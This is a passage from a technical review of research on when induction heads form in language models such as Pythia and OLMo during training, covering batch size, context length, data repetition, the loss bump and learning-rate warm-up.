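| OLMo 1B | 3 | 10 billion tokens | 0.3% | 3,048 billion | 100% |
| OLMoE | 4 | 41 billion tokens | 0.8% | 1,677 billion | 33% |

Two-thirds of the final induction heads are in place within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. In Pythia-1B and OLMo 1B, that is two heads out of three. For OLMoE, Xu's text gives the milestone as two heads out of four, which is only half. Reaching two-thirds would take three.

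The percentages depend as much on the length of the runs as on how quickly the heads form. Pythia-1B has the highest percentage but the lowest token count, because its run was only about a tenth as long as OLMo 1B's. Its percentage is also an upper bound, since the screen skipped steps 1,000 and 2,000. If both heads were already strong at step 1,000, the percentage would be 0.7%.

The dates for the complete sets are even less certain, because each depends on a single head. In OLMo 1B, L12·H8's ratio rises from 1 to 56 over the run, just above the threshold of 50. With a threshold of 60, it would not count as a final induction head, and the complete set would probably date from about 10 billion tokens instead of 3 trillion. L7·H0 in Pythia-1B is a clearer case of a head that joined late. It did not pass at 6 billion tokens but ended with a ratio of 113.

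Xu finds that the number of heads above the threshold reaches roughly its final level within 6 to 25 billion tokens in all three models. In OLMo 1B, at least three heads pass the threshold at 23 billion tokens, but one of the final three doesn't pass until the end. At least one of the heads that pass at 23 billion must therefore be missing from the final set. A later section examines this turnover.

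Weaker induction behaviour also spreads to more heads after the first strong induction head forms. In Pythia-1B's null test, the number of heads above the 99th percentile and the highest real ratio both rose after step 1,000, but they were close to their final values by 10.5 billion tokens, or 3.5% of training.

Xu concludes from the early recall that a researcher can find most of a model's induction heads in a checkpoint from 10 to 40 billion tokens. Such a checkpoint is more reliable for finding candidates than for predicting which heads will matter at the end of training, because some of the heads it identifies later stop doing induction.

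### How large a model does the evidence cover?

Olsson and colleagues examined the largest model in these studies, which has 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Four of their six full-scale models have more than 100 million parameters, although Xu describes their analysis as limited to models of at most that size. The evidence from the largest model is thin because it has only 14 snapshots and the team ran no ablations on any full-scale model. Their estimates of when induction heads form in these models therefore depend on attention patterns and loss.

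Attention patterns are less reliable for identifying induction heads in the largest of these models. In the models with more than 16 layers (2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters), Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend to the induction target but make the model less likely to predict it. A prefix-matching score alone would count these as induction heads, although they don't meet the paper's definition.

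Pythia-6.9B is the largest model with public checkpoints for which these studies date the formation of induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt place it at around step 1,000, as they do for the smaller models. Aoyama and colleagues include Pythia-6.9B in the data for their equation and find that model size has no significant effect on when induction heads emerge. They point out that current language models are orders of magnitude larger and that the pattern still needs testing at those sizes.

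Tigges and colleagues provide indirect evidence about Pythia-12B. They did not search the 6.9B and 12B models for task-related heads because of the compute required, but they measured both models' performance on the tasks during training. All the models above 160 million parameters learned to complete a range of years at roughly the same rate. In the models whose heads they examined, this ability appeared immediately after the induction heads did. Induction heads are therefore unlikely to form much later in Pythia-12B than in the smaller models, unless the largest models learn the task in another way.

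Results were less uniform on the task of choosing between two names. Models from 410M to 2.8B parameters learned it fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned it at about the pace of Pythia-160M. The task also needs other specialised heads, which formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training in the models the team examined, so the slower learning doesn't show that induction heads formed late.

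## What determines when they form?

The number of sequences per batch and their length together predict fairly well when induction heads start to form. How often the text repeats itself affects whether they form, how quickly, and how strongly. Model size seems to matter little above about 50 million parameters, although the evidence for this is weaker than it looks.

### Batch size and context length

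The number of training tokens a model sees before induction heads form varies between models. In Pythia, they appear after 2 billion tokens. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) studied why models' predictions match human reading times less well after a certain point in training. They trained small GPT-2-style models with several batch sizes and found that induction heads appeared after about 64 million tokens, and that changing the batch size changed when they formed.

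Aoyama and colleagues then fitted an equation for the number of steps U before induction scores begin to rise:

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), with T = e^13.26, or about 574,000

B is the number of sequences in a batch, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence (the context length). Each step uses B × C tokens, so the equation in tokens is N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

They fitted it to 35 models. Six were Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The team trained the other 29 on a billion tokens of web text: 15 with 50 million parameters, seven with 125 million and seven with 350 million. For the 50-million-parameter models, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences with the context length fixed at 1,024 tokens, and varied the context length with the batch size fixed at 16.

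Pythia has a batch size B of 1,024 sequences and a context length C of 2,048 tokens, so 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62) gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens at 2.1 million tokens a step. For a small run with B = 16 and C = 1,024, the same formula gives about 2,800 steps but only 46 million tokens, which is about seven times as many steps and one-eighteenth as much text.

Larger batches reduce the number of steps because each update averages over more text, which makes it less noisy and its progress more reliable. But doubling the batch makes each step less than twice as useful. According to the equation, it cuts the steps by 23%, and since each step uses twice as many tokens, the total number of tokens rises by 55%. Doubling the context cuts the steps by 35% and raises the total by 30%.

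The predicted date for Pythia, 0.8 billion tokens, is earlier than the usual figure of 2 billion mainly because it marks when induction starts to rise, whereas the heads are already strong at the 2-billion-token checkpoint. The prediction may still be slightly early, since the deduplicated Pythia-410M showed almost no induction at step 512, or about 1.1 billion tokens.

OLMo 1B uses about as many tokens per step as Pythia, and the equation predicts that its induction heads start forming at 0.7 to 0.8 billion tokens, whether its sequences have 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. An induction head at the model's first public checkpoint, at 2 billion tokens, would therefore be consistent with the equation.

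Aoyama and colleagues got a different equation when they dated induction by the rise in copying accuracy instead of the rise in head scores. The exponents grew to 0.59 for batch size and 0.80 for context. This moves the start only from about 390 steps to 450 for Pythia, but from 2,800 steps to about 9,200 for the run with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Dating induction by accuracy will therefore show a larger difference between small-batch and large-batch training than dating it by head scores.

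### How well does the equation fit?

The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of .986, but this overstates how accurate the equation is. Both counts equal a number of steps multiplied by B × C, which varies about 4,000-fold across the 35 models, so even a poor prediction of the steps would give a high correlation.

As a stricter test, Aoyama and colleagues divided the models into five groups and predicted how many training steps each group's models took to form induction heads, using an equation fitted to the other four groups. The predictions accounted for 77% to 93% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of steps.

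They also trained six configurations with three random seeds each. The table compares the equation's predictions with the average dates, converted here from the logarithms in the paper.

| Batch (sequences) | Context (tokens) | Predicted steps | Observed steps | Observed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
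| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The random seed makes little difference to when induction heads form. The standard deviation across seeds is about 2% to 16% of the formation date, depending on the configuration. In the last two rows, the dates may look somewhat closer together than they are, because the team's checkpoints were widely spaced by then.

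The equation's errors are mostly larger than the differences between seeds, so they aren't just noise. At a batch size of 16, the equation predicts that going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens of context will cut the steps before the heads form by 35%, but the actual reduction was only 11%. Going from 128 to 512 sequences per batch cut the steps by 16%, against a predicted 40%. The benefit of adding text to each step seems to shrink as steps get larger, which a single power law can't capture. Aoyama and colleagues connect this to the critical batch size, beyond which averaging over more text barely improves an update.

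The equation is not badly wrong for Pythia, even though Pythia's batches are twice as large as any the team trained with. When refitted to the six configurations in the table, which include no Pythia models, it still predicts that induction heads start forming in Pythia at about 330 steps, or 0.7 billion tokens.

The constant T probably also depends on settings that the equation omits. Every model the team trained had the same peak learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The data therefore can't show how much sooner or later induction heads would form at a different rate.

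### Does model size matter?

When Aoyama and colleagues added model size to the equation, they found no sign that larger models form induction heads earlier or later (the exponent for model size was −0.003, p = .966).

The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from −0.130 to 0.125. For a model 100 times larger, about the difference between Pythia-70M and Pythia-6.9B, the interval includes anything from 45% fewer steps to 78% more, so the high p-value doesn't show that the effect is zero.

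The Pythia models also provide less evidence about the effect of size than their range of sizes suggests. All six use the same context length and a batch size of 1,024, which no other model in the sample uses, and their training data differs from that of the other 29 models. They can therefore be compared only with each other, and their formation dates all fall in the same sparse stretch of checkpoints. The models that vary in batch size or context length range only from 50 million to 350 million parameters. The data therefore support a narrower claim than "agnostic to model size": size has no large effect between 50 million and 350 million parameters across several settings, and no effect detectable with Pythia's checkpoints up to 6.9 billion parameters at one setting.

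Size does seem to matter below that range. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* used Pythia's training settings for four small models. For each model, it chose a window covering the formation of one strong induction head, ending when the head's score settles at 0.4 to 0.5.

| Model | Head | End of window (step) |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | L3·H3 | 1,999 |
| 31M | L4·H3 | 1,199 |
| 70M | L4·H3 | 999 |
| 160M | L5·H10 | 799 |

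With the same batch and context, the larger models finish earlier. In the 14M model, the steep part of the rise doesn't begin until about step 1,200, three times as late as the equation predicts. Each window follows only one head and its ends are approximate, but the difference between steps 800 and 2,000 is too large for those limitations to explain. The 14M model has only 128 residual-stream dimensions and four heads per layer, so it may have too little room to fit the circuit in easily alongside everything else it is learning.

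There is a theoretical reason to expect that, once a model is large enough, its size stops affecting when induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer that reads item-label pairs and must then give the label of a repeated item. The model has 28D² weights, where D is the dimension of each item's vector. They proved that training can move these weights in only 19 independent directions, however large D is. In their experiments, three of those directions were enough to build the induction head, and removing the other 16 left its formation almost unchanged.

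Widening this model adds weights but no new ways to perform induction, and the derived formation time depends on the number of pairs in the context. The proof assumes that every weight starts at zero and that each update uses the exact average over all possible data, neither of which holds in real pretraining. Still, the result makes it less surprising that formation time doesn't depend on model size, since a 7-billion-parameter model has to learn the same small circuit as a 70-million-parameter one, from the same repeated text.

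### How often and how reliably text repeats

Induction helps a model only if its training text contains repetition. Aoyama and colleagues measured two aspects of this repetition for bigrams (pairs of neighbouring tokens). Frequency, P_A, is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same sequence. Reliability, P_B, is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before.

In the invented sequence "red fox ran home red fox hid", with one token per word, two of the seven tokens are repeats (the second "red" and the second "fox"), so the frequency is 2/7, or about 0.29. "Fox" follows "red" both times, but "ran" follows the first "fox" and "hid" follows the second, so the reliability is 1/2.

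To see how much of each a model needs, the team generated artificial text from the bigram statistics of CC-100, a collection of web pages. They trained 60 models with a context of 64 tokens, each on a different combination of frequency and reliability. Then they fitted a curve to the highest prefix-matching score in each model. The boundary between models with and without strong induction heads was

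P_B = 0.156 × P_A^−0.378

The boundary for formation is where the fitted score equals 0.5, so weaker heads can form somewhat below it. To reach the boundary, the reliability must be about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01, about 0.37 at 0.1, and still 0.16 at 0.9. The fitted score is more than twice as sensitive to reliability as to frequency. This makes sense because copying helps only occasionally when a repeated token has an unpredictable successor.

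The boundary doesn't carry over directly to natural text. The table applies it to average rates that Aoyama and colleagues measured with GPT-2's tokenizer.

| Text | Context | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability at the boundary | Induction heads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-100 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.48 | No |
| CC-100 | 64 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 | Yes |
| CC-100 | 2,048 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Yes |
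| The Pile | 2,048 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.18 | Yes (Pythia) |

Models trained on CC-100 with a context of 64 form induction heads even though the text is far below the boundary. Averages are probably misleading here, because every word in the artificial text has the same chance of repeating, while natural text contains names, phrases and boilerplate that repeat much more reliably than the words around them. A model could learn induction from these reliable repeats alone.

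The boundary is more useful for explaining why the models with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens formed no induction heads. More than 95% of CC-100 sequences that short contain no repeated bigram. The Pile, by contrast, is so repetitive that Pythia is far from the boundary.

More repetition strengthens induction, but its effect on when induction starts is less certain. In another experiment, the team kept batch size and context length fixed and changed the share of natural sequences that contained a repeated bigram. At 30%, no induction heads formed. Above that, more repetition made the induction score rise faster and end higher. The rise also tended to start earlier, but with so few runs the trend wasn't statistically significant (p = .12). Even if the start didn't change, an experimenter using a threshold score to date formation would record a later date for less repetitive text, because a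 slower rise takes longer to reach the threshold.

Repetition alone isn't enough either. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on text generated by processes in which the next token didn't depend on the current one. No head in these models attended in the induction pattern, even with frequency and reliability both set to 0.9. Some of the models still copied well, and some of their heads made the right token more likely. Aoyama and colleagues don't know how these models copy, and suggest there may be another mechanism that prefix matching doesn't detect.

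Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that repeated bigrams drive induction in a large model. They trained billion-parameter models on the Pile using Pythia's settings. In one, they ignored the loss on every token that completed a repeated bigram, 31.7% of the total, so the model saw the repeats as input but was not trained to predict them. By step 5,000, it continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. When they ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, accuracy was 93.5%, so losing nearly a third of the training signal does not by itself explain the drop.

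The treatment didn't eliminate copying. After 19,900 steps, accuracy had recovered to about a third of the ordinary model's. Some of this may be due to near-repeats, which are different tokens with similar vectors, such as "National" with and without a leading space. When the team also ignored the loss on near-repeats, which raised the share of excluded tokens to 52.5%, the final accuracy was about a ninth of the ordinary model's.

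### Why longer contexts can also delay induction

In the equation, longer contexts mean fewer steps, but experiments on artificial tasks suggest the opposite. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to read a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and produce the matching value. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the list made learning take almost five times as long. Muşat and colleagues proved that in their simplified model, the time grows with the square of the number of pairs.

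Longer lists are harder to learn because an untrained head spreads its attention across all positions. With N pairs, only about 1/N of the attention falls on the right position, so the training signal for attending there is weak. Induction needs two attention layers to find the right position, and in Muşat and colleagues' model the combined signal shrinks as 1/N².

Aoyama and colleagues reconcile the results by separating three effects of a longer context. It puts more tokens into each update, contains more repeated bigrams, and makes the right earlier token harder to find. In the artificial tasks, each sequence ends with a single question, so a longer sequence adds distractors without adding questions to learn from. In language modelling, the model makes a prediction at every position, so doubling the sequence length doubles the number of predictions it can learn from. The first two effects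 therefore outweigh the third in their experiments.

Repetition within a sequence also makes the search easier. Zucchet and colleagues made the queried key appear several times in the list, which sped up learning by up to a factor of four. Too much repetition let the model answer with the most common value, and it then did worse on lists without repeats. Muşat and colleagues suggest that natural text has a similar benefit because its words cluster, which brings repeats closer together and so shortens the context that matters.

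If the gains from extra tokens and repeats level off while the search keeps getting harder, very long contexts should eventually delay induction. Aoyama and colleagues saw a hint of this in runs with contexts up to 4,096 tokens, but they don't know whether it is systematic. The small benefit of going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens in their seeded runs is also consistent with this explanation.

Anthropic's small models may be another example. If each of their training steps used 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens, the equation predicts that formation starts at about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the 1 to 3 billion that Olsson and colleagues reported. The models also had different training data, and the team dated the change differently, so context length may not explain the gap. Still, the equation looks unreliable for contexts much longer than 2,048 tokens, which most current language models use.

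### Does a particular part of the training data trigger formation?

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* tested whether induction scores rise abruptly because the model has just encountered especially instructive text. It estimated how much each training sequence contributed to one induction head, using influence functions, which approximate how a measurement on a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The measurement was how strongly the head promotes the correct token on repeated random sequences. For Pythia-14M, the study scored all 1,024,000 sequences from steps 1,000 to 1,999.

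The most influential sequences were full of repetition: LaTeX, XML, lists of database entries, and strings of nonsense such as "AczgAczgAczg". The top 10% of sequences accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. The study tested these estimates by retraining models of up to 160 million parameters on changed data. Leaving out the most influential sequences delayed the head or weakened it during the window, and showing them twice made it form sooner. Removing or repeating random sequences had little effect. Text matched to the influential sequences on repeated bigrams and trigrams had a smaller effect than those sequences, so simple repetition counts don't capture everything that makes a sequence useful.

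These interventions change the speed of formation more than the outcome. With or without them, the heads eventually reached similar scores. Even at the end of the window, the differences were modest when the study added artificial sequences modelled on the influential ones:

| Model | Sequences added | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
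| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The patterns all came from text that influenced the 14M model, but they worked about as well in the 160M model. Patterns taken from the 160M model's own influential text raised its score only to 0.521. Models of different sizes evidently learn induction from much the same kinds of text.

The influential sequences were spread evenly over the steps the study examined, not concentrated around the time of the rise. This is weak evidence by itself, because developers shuffle pretraining text, which should produce an even spread. A swap experiment on the 14M model is more informative. The study replaced the influential sequences in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 or 1,900 to 2,000. All three replacements worked better than random text, so the model didn't need particular sequences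 at a particular moment.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* concludes that the model makes steady progress until it has trained on a critical number of tokens. The evidence fits steady progress but not a fixed token threshold, since induction heads in the seeded runs were observed to form anywhere from 21 million to 426 million tokens into training.

The study's most extreme intervention also fits the batch-size equation. Ignoring a random 95% of the training sequences in the window, which left about 51 of the 1,024 in each batch, did not stop induction from developing in the 14M model. By the equation, induction should need about three times as many steps to form with batches that small, but only 15% as many tokens, so the intervention should slow formation without stopping it.

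## What does the bump in the loss curve look like, and what does it reflect?

The loss bump is a short period early in training when the loss, after falling more and more slowly, falls faster again and then levels off. Olsson and colleagues found that it coincides with the formation of induction heads, and that predictions in repeated text change the most. In small models, they also showed that changing the architecture to make induction easier moves the bump. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the bump and the induction heads appear at about the same time. It is unclear whether Pythia or OLMo has a bump.

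### The shape of the bump

Despite its name, the bump isn't a rise in the loss. During most of a training run, each stretch of training lowers the loss by less than the one before. During the bump, this pattern briefly reverses, as in this invented example:

| Equal stretch of training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

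The loss falls throughout, but it falls more in the fourth stretch than in the third. The curve flattens, drops and flattens again. Olsson and colleagues describe this as the only place in training where the curve isn't convex, although they also mention an unexplained loss spike in one of their six-layer models.

They give no figure for the bump's height, but they point out that the loss averages over many thousands of tokens, so learning a skill such as arithmetic would barely affect it. A change large enough to show in the average must affect many predictions.

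The width of the bump is also uncertain, because the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens comes from the in-context learning score (loss late in a text minus loss early in it) rather than from the bump itself.

The bump is easiest to see in the small models, which have 200 snapshots each. The one-layer model's loss curve has no bump. Models with two or more layers follow that curve until their bump, then drop below it.

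For the full-scale models, the paper plots the loss only at saved snapshots. At most one snapshot falls inside the window, so the plots can't show the bump's shape. They also use a logarithmic scale for training tokens, which can make even a smooth curve start flat and then steepen. A bend in the curve therefore isn't necessarily evidence of a bump.

Olsson and colleagues also plot the slope of the loss against the logarithm of training tokens, which measures how much the loss falls each time training grows by a given factor. If the loss falls from 3.5 to 3.2 while the number of tokens doubles, the slope is −0.3 / ln 2, or about −0.43. They report that the loss falls faster in larger models before the bump and in smaller models after it. But they also comment that it isn't surprising for small models to learn more quickly early in training, which contradicts this description and leaves the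 direction of the reversal less clear than the reversal itself. The reversal is further evidence that training changes in this window, but it doesn't identify the cause.

### In-context learning before and after

Before the window, the loss is less than 0.15 lower at token 500 than at token 50. Afterwards, it is about 0.4 lower.

This increase is the paper's closest measure of the bump's size, but it isn't the bump's height in the average loss, because that average includes early tokens, which benefit less from context, and the loss is also falling for other reasons.

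Olsson and colleagues estimate that over 75% of the final in-context learning forms during the window. That requires the gap to have been below 0.1 at the start.

The choice of tokens 50 and 500 is somewhat arbitrary, so they also measured how the loss changes across the whole context. Before the training window, the loss largely stops falling after about token 50 in the context. After the window, it keeps falling well beyond that token.

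The final score hardly depends on model size. A two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model both reach a gap of about 0.4, while the one-layer model never gets close. Comparing the last token of the 8,192-token context with various earlier tokens gave a similar result.

Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of this advantage in the first ten tokens. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 4.0 at token 50 to 3.6 at token 500, and a large model's falls from 2.6 to 2.2. Both have a score of −0.4, but the large model's improvement was probably harder to achieve, because it had already made the easy predictions. Equal scores therefore don't mean that induction heads contribute equally. Olsson and colleagues don't know why the scores are so nearly the same.

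### Which predictions change?

To find out what changes during the bump, Olsson and colleagues chose one token from each of 10,000 texts and recorded the model's loss on those tokens at every snapshot. They treated each snapshot's 10,000 losses as a vector.

They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these vectors vary most, and plotted the first two. A single analysis covered 2,400 snapshots of the twelve small models. Each model traces a path across the plot as it trains, and the path turns sharply during the window because training starts to improve a different mix of predictions.

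A curved path is weak evidence by itself, because principal component analysis often produces an arc from gradual change. The comparison with the one-layer model is more informative, because that model trained on the same text in the same order and its path has no such turn.

In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, most of the large changes in the model's predictions are on tokens that occur more than once. The model gets better at predicting "leys", the last of the four tokens in "The Dursleys", because the name has already appeared. It gets worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". We would expect both changes if the model had started copying what followed a token the last time it appeared.

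One paragraph is only an illustration, so the team also checked whether removing a head undoes the overall change. For each small model, they subtracted the 10,000 losses at the start of the window from those at the end, and scaled the resulting vector to length one. Then they removed one head at a time and took the dot product of this vector with the change in losses that the removal caused. A negative dot product means that removing the head partly reverses the change that occurred during the window.

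Here is an invented example with two tokens instead of 10,000:

| Token | Change in loss during the window | Change in loss when the head is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated as before | −2.0 | +1.5 |
| Followed by something new | +0.5 | −0.3 |

The first column has length 2.06, so the dot product is (−2.0 × 1.5 + 0.5 × −0.3) / 2.06, or about −1.5. Removing this head makes the model worse at repeats and less likely to be misled by them. Induction heads in the small models gave negative dot products like this one.

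One exception was a head that developed in the second half of the six-layer attention-only model's training. Removing it had a similar effect, although it wasn't an induction head. Olsson and colleagues don't know what it does.

### Moving the bump

These results don't show that induction heads cause the bump, since something else could cause both. To test whether the heads cause it, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction no longer needed two layers.

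In the modified "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at each position with the previous position's key:

new kⱼ = s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. At s = 1 the head works normally, and at s = 0 it uses only the previous position's key. In "The cat sat", the key at "sat" can now contain information about "cat", so a head can perform induction without a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

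If induction heads cause the bump, one-layer models should now have the bump too, and models with more layers might have it earlier. If induction heads are only one of several causes, some of the improvement in in-context learning should happen earlier, while the rest happens when it did before.

The one-layer smeared-key model went through the transition, while an ordinary one-layer model trained in the same way did not. The two-layer smeared-key model went through it earlier than its ordinary counterpart. The induction heads, the bump and the improvement in in-context learning all shifted together. The text also mentions "larger models", but the section on model details lists only one-layer and two-layer versions.

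This is good evidence that access to the previous token limits when the transition can happen. It is weaker evidence that induction heads alone are responsible, because smeared keys give every head access to the previous token, for any purpose.

Removing heads provides more direct evidence. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads from the start of the bump to the end of training. Removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the damage worsens ordinary prediction, leaving more tokens that context can help predict.

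The results are harder to interpret in small models that also have feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Removing an attention head changes the input to those layers and may disrupt them even if the head does not contribute to in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider the evidence strong for attention-only models but only suggestive for small models with feed-forward layers.

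The evidence from full-scale models is correlational because no heads were removed from them. A model may learn many ways to combine heads across layers at about the time of the bump, and induction could be just one of them. Larger models have more heads and so more room for other combinations, which means induction heads could account for less of the bump in them than in small models.

### Do Pythia and OLMo show the bump?

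Saved Pythia checkpoints don't settle the question. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied how Pythia models learn to choose between two names. As a check, they measured Pythia-160M's loss on a fixed sample of the Pile.

| Step | Loss | Average fall per 1,000 steps since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.734 | |
| 2,000 | 3.140 | 0.594 |
| 3,000 | 2.964 | 0.176 |
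| 5,000 | 2.801 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 2.677 | 0.025 |

The loss shows no sign of a bump after step 1,000, since it falls more slowly in each interval than in the one before. But the previous-token head in this model forms mostly between steps 512 and 1,000, and induction heads may form largely in the same interval. A bump could therefore have occurred before the first row, or been too short to show up in checkpoints 1,000 steps apart.

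*Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) describes a second run that saved a new 160M model more often, every 50 steps from step 100 to step 3,000. That is about one checkpoint per 100 million tokens, enough to detect a bump lasting several hundred steps.

The loss figures reported for this run don't show whether its loss curve has a bump. From step 2,000 onward, its loss is within 0.056 of the official deduplicated model's, but at step 1,000 the two differ by 0.287. One possible reason for the larger gap at step 1,000 is that one run goes through the same changes slightly earlier, while the loss is falling steeply. A difference at a single checkpoint can't show whether induction is involved.

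Training logs are a better place to look for the bump than checkpoints, because they can record the loss far more often. Van der Wal and colleagues refer readers to online logs for all the PolyPythias runs. Their paper plots the training loss only for the two outlier 410M runs, to show their loss spikes, which are a sign of instability and are different from the induction bump.

The problem is worse for OLMo 1B and OLMoE, whose checkpoints start later and are further apart. The checkpoint studies therefore don't show whether these public runs have a bump. The answer may already be in the runs' training logs or in loss curves published elsewhere.

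### Could learning-rate warm-up cause it?

Developers usually start training with a very small learning rate and raise it over the first few hundred or few thousand steps. This warm-up could affect the shape of the loss curve around the time induction heads form.

In the small models, the learning rate reaches its peak during the transition, since warm-up lasts for the first 1.5 billion tokens and the transition happens at roughly 1 to 3 billion. In the two largest models, the number of tokens per step also increases at some point after 2.15 billion tokens, possibly inside the transition window. Olsson and colleagues report these details, but write that the window doesn't appear to coincide with any scheduled change.

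Changes to the training schedule can show up in the loss curve. When the team reduced weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, the loss curves of all the small models bent slightly at the same step, about 5 billion tokens into training and after the models' transition.

Warm-up alone can't explain the bump in the small models, though. The one-layer model had the same warm-up but no bump. The smeared-key models had the same schedule as their ordinary counterparts, yet the one-layer version had a bump and the two-layer version's bump came earlier. Warm-up could still affect when the transition starts and how steep it looks.

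In Pythia, the formation of induction heads overlaps more with learning-rate warm-up. Van der Wal and colleagues put the end of warm-up at around step 2,000, or 4.2 billion tokens. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B have strong induction heads by step 1,000, so these heads form while the learning rate is still rising. If the Pythia logs show a bump, its timing alone won't be enough to separate the effects of induction and warm-up.

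The extra PolyPythias runs don't solve this problem, because they all use the same schedule. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the models' representations of linguistic information change fastest at around step 2,000, then more slowly as the learning rate falls, so the schedule may affect the pace of many changes in early training. Testing the schedule's effect on induction would require runs that differ only in their warm-up.

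### A task that gets worse as the loss improves

Average loss can fall while some predictions get worse, as happened with "Mrs Potter". Dahiya and Blondin studied a larger example, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A model should continue with "Mary", but one that copies the name appearing most often in the sentence will favour "John".

An answer counted as correct when the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Early in training, accuracy fell well below that before rising to nearly 100%.

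| Model | Step with lowest accuracy | Accuracy at that step |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 2,000 | 31.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 2,000 | 29.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 1,000 | 36.3% |

In the densely saved 160M run, accuracy was lowest at step 2,850. Accuracy also fell below 50% in all nine PolyPythias 160M runs tested, with an average low of 27.7%. At step 2,000, it fell to 32.3% in Pythia-6.9B and 42.0% in Pythia-12B.

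At its low point, Pythia-160M gives the repeated name a probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. On almost 99% of the prompts, its top prediction is neither name. The model consistently ranks the repeated name above the correct one, but it is not confidently answering "John". Meanwhile, its overall loss continues to fall.

Dahiya and Blondin argue that heads that copy the repeated name become effective before the model has learned to suppress that name. They identified heads that seemed to harm the answer, then tested them on prompts with different names and sentence templates. They replaced each head's output with its average output on sentences with no repeated name. This moved all four models towards the correct name, although the effect in the densely saved run was only just distinguishable from zero.

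They then tested whether these heads copy a particular name. Without changing the prompt, they replaced the information the heads read from the first "John" with information from a different name. The heads then boosted the new name instead. In Pythia-160M, the original name's logit fell by 2.0 and the new name's rose by 2.3.

The correction comes later. In the fully trained Pythia-160M, L8·H9 contributes more to the right answer than any other head. It attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. Its attention to that position rises from less than 1% at step 2,000 to 85% by step 3,000.

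To test whether this missing correction explains the low accuracy, they copied the finished head's weights into the model from when its accuracy was lowest. They did the same with the corresponding head in each of the two larger models.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share of the eventual improvement in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 31.7% | 68.7% | 35% |
| Pythia-410M | 29.3% | 89.3% | 68% |
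| Pythia-1B | 36.3% | 81.0% | 41% |

One head can supply much of the missing correction, but not all of it. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads instead achieved at most 11% of the improvement. In the two smaller models, multiplying the immature head's output by 16 still left accuracy below 50%, so the head's output wasn't just too weak.

The link to induction heads is less certain. A textbook induction head at the final "to" would find the earlier "to" and promote the word after it, "the", rather than "John". Dahiya and Blondin didn't test whether their copying heads are also induction heads. Their set of 17 heads in Pythia-410M includes L10·H9 and L11·H14, which Li identified as induction heads. But their Pythia-1B set doesn't include L4·H4 or L7·H0, two of the three heads that pass Xu's induction test at the end of training. If the studies used the same versions of these models, the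 copying heads and induction heads overlap only partially.

It is also unclear why copying develops first. Suppression may not be useful until the model has started copying too much, or the training data may favour that order. Dahiya and Blondin found support for the second possibility by training tiny models on three-symbol sequences where copying the last symbol was usually right but a rarer pattern required a different answer. Accuracy on the rarer pattern fell below chance in all ten runs, so a mostly reliable copying rule is enough to produce this kind of dip, at least in a very simple task.

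## What happens inside the network as induction heads form?

In Pythia models, attention to the previous token appears first, and induction follows so closely that the public checkpoints are too far apart to separate the steps in between. Experiments on small models trained to study this process suggest that previous-token heads and induction heads start to connect before either has its final attention pattern. They also suggest that the change is abrupt because the circuit has several parts, each of little use until the others work. Attempts to predict from early weights which head will become an induction head have mostly failed.

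### Previous-token attention comes first

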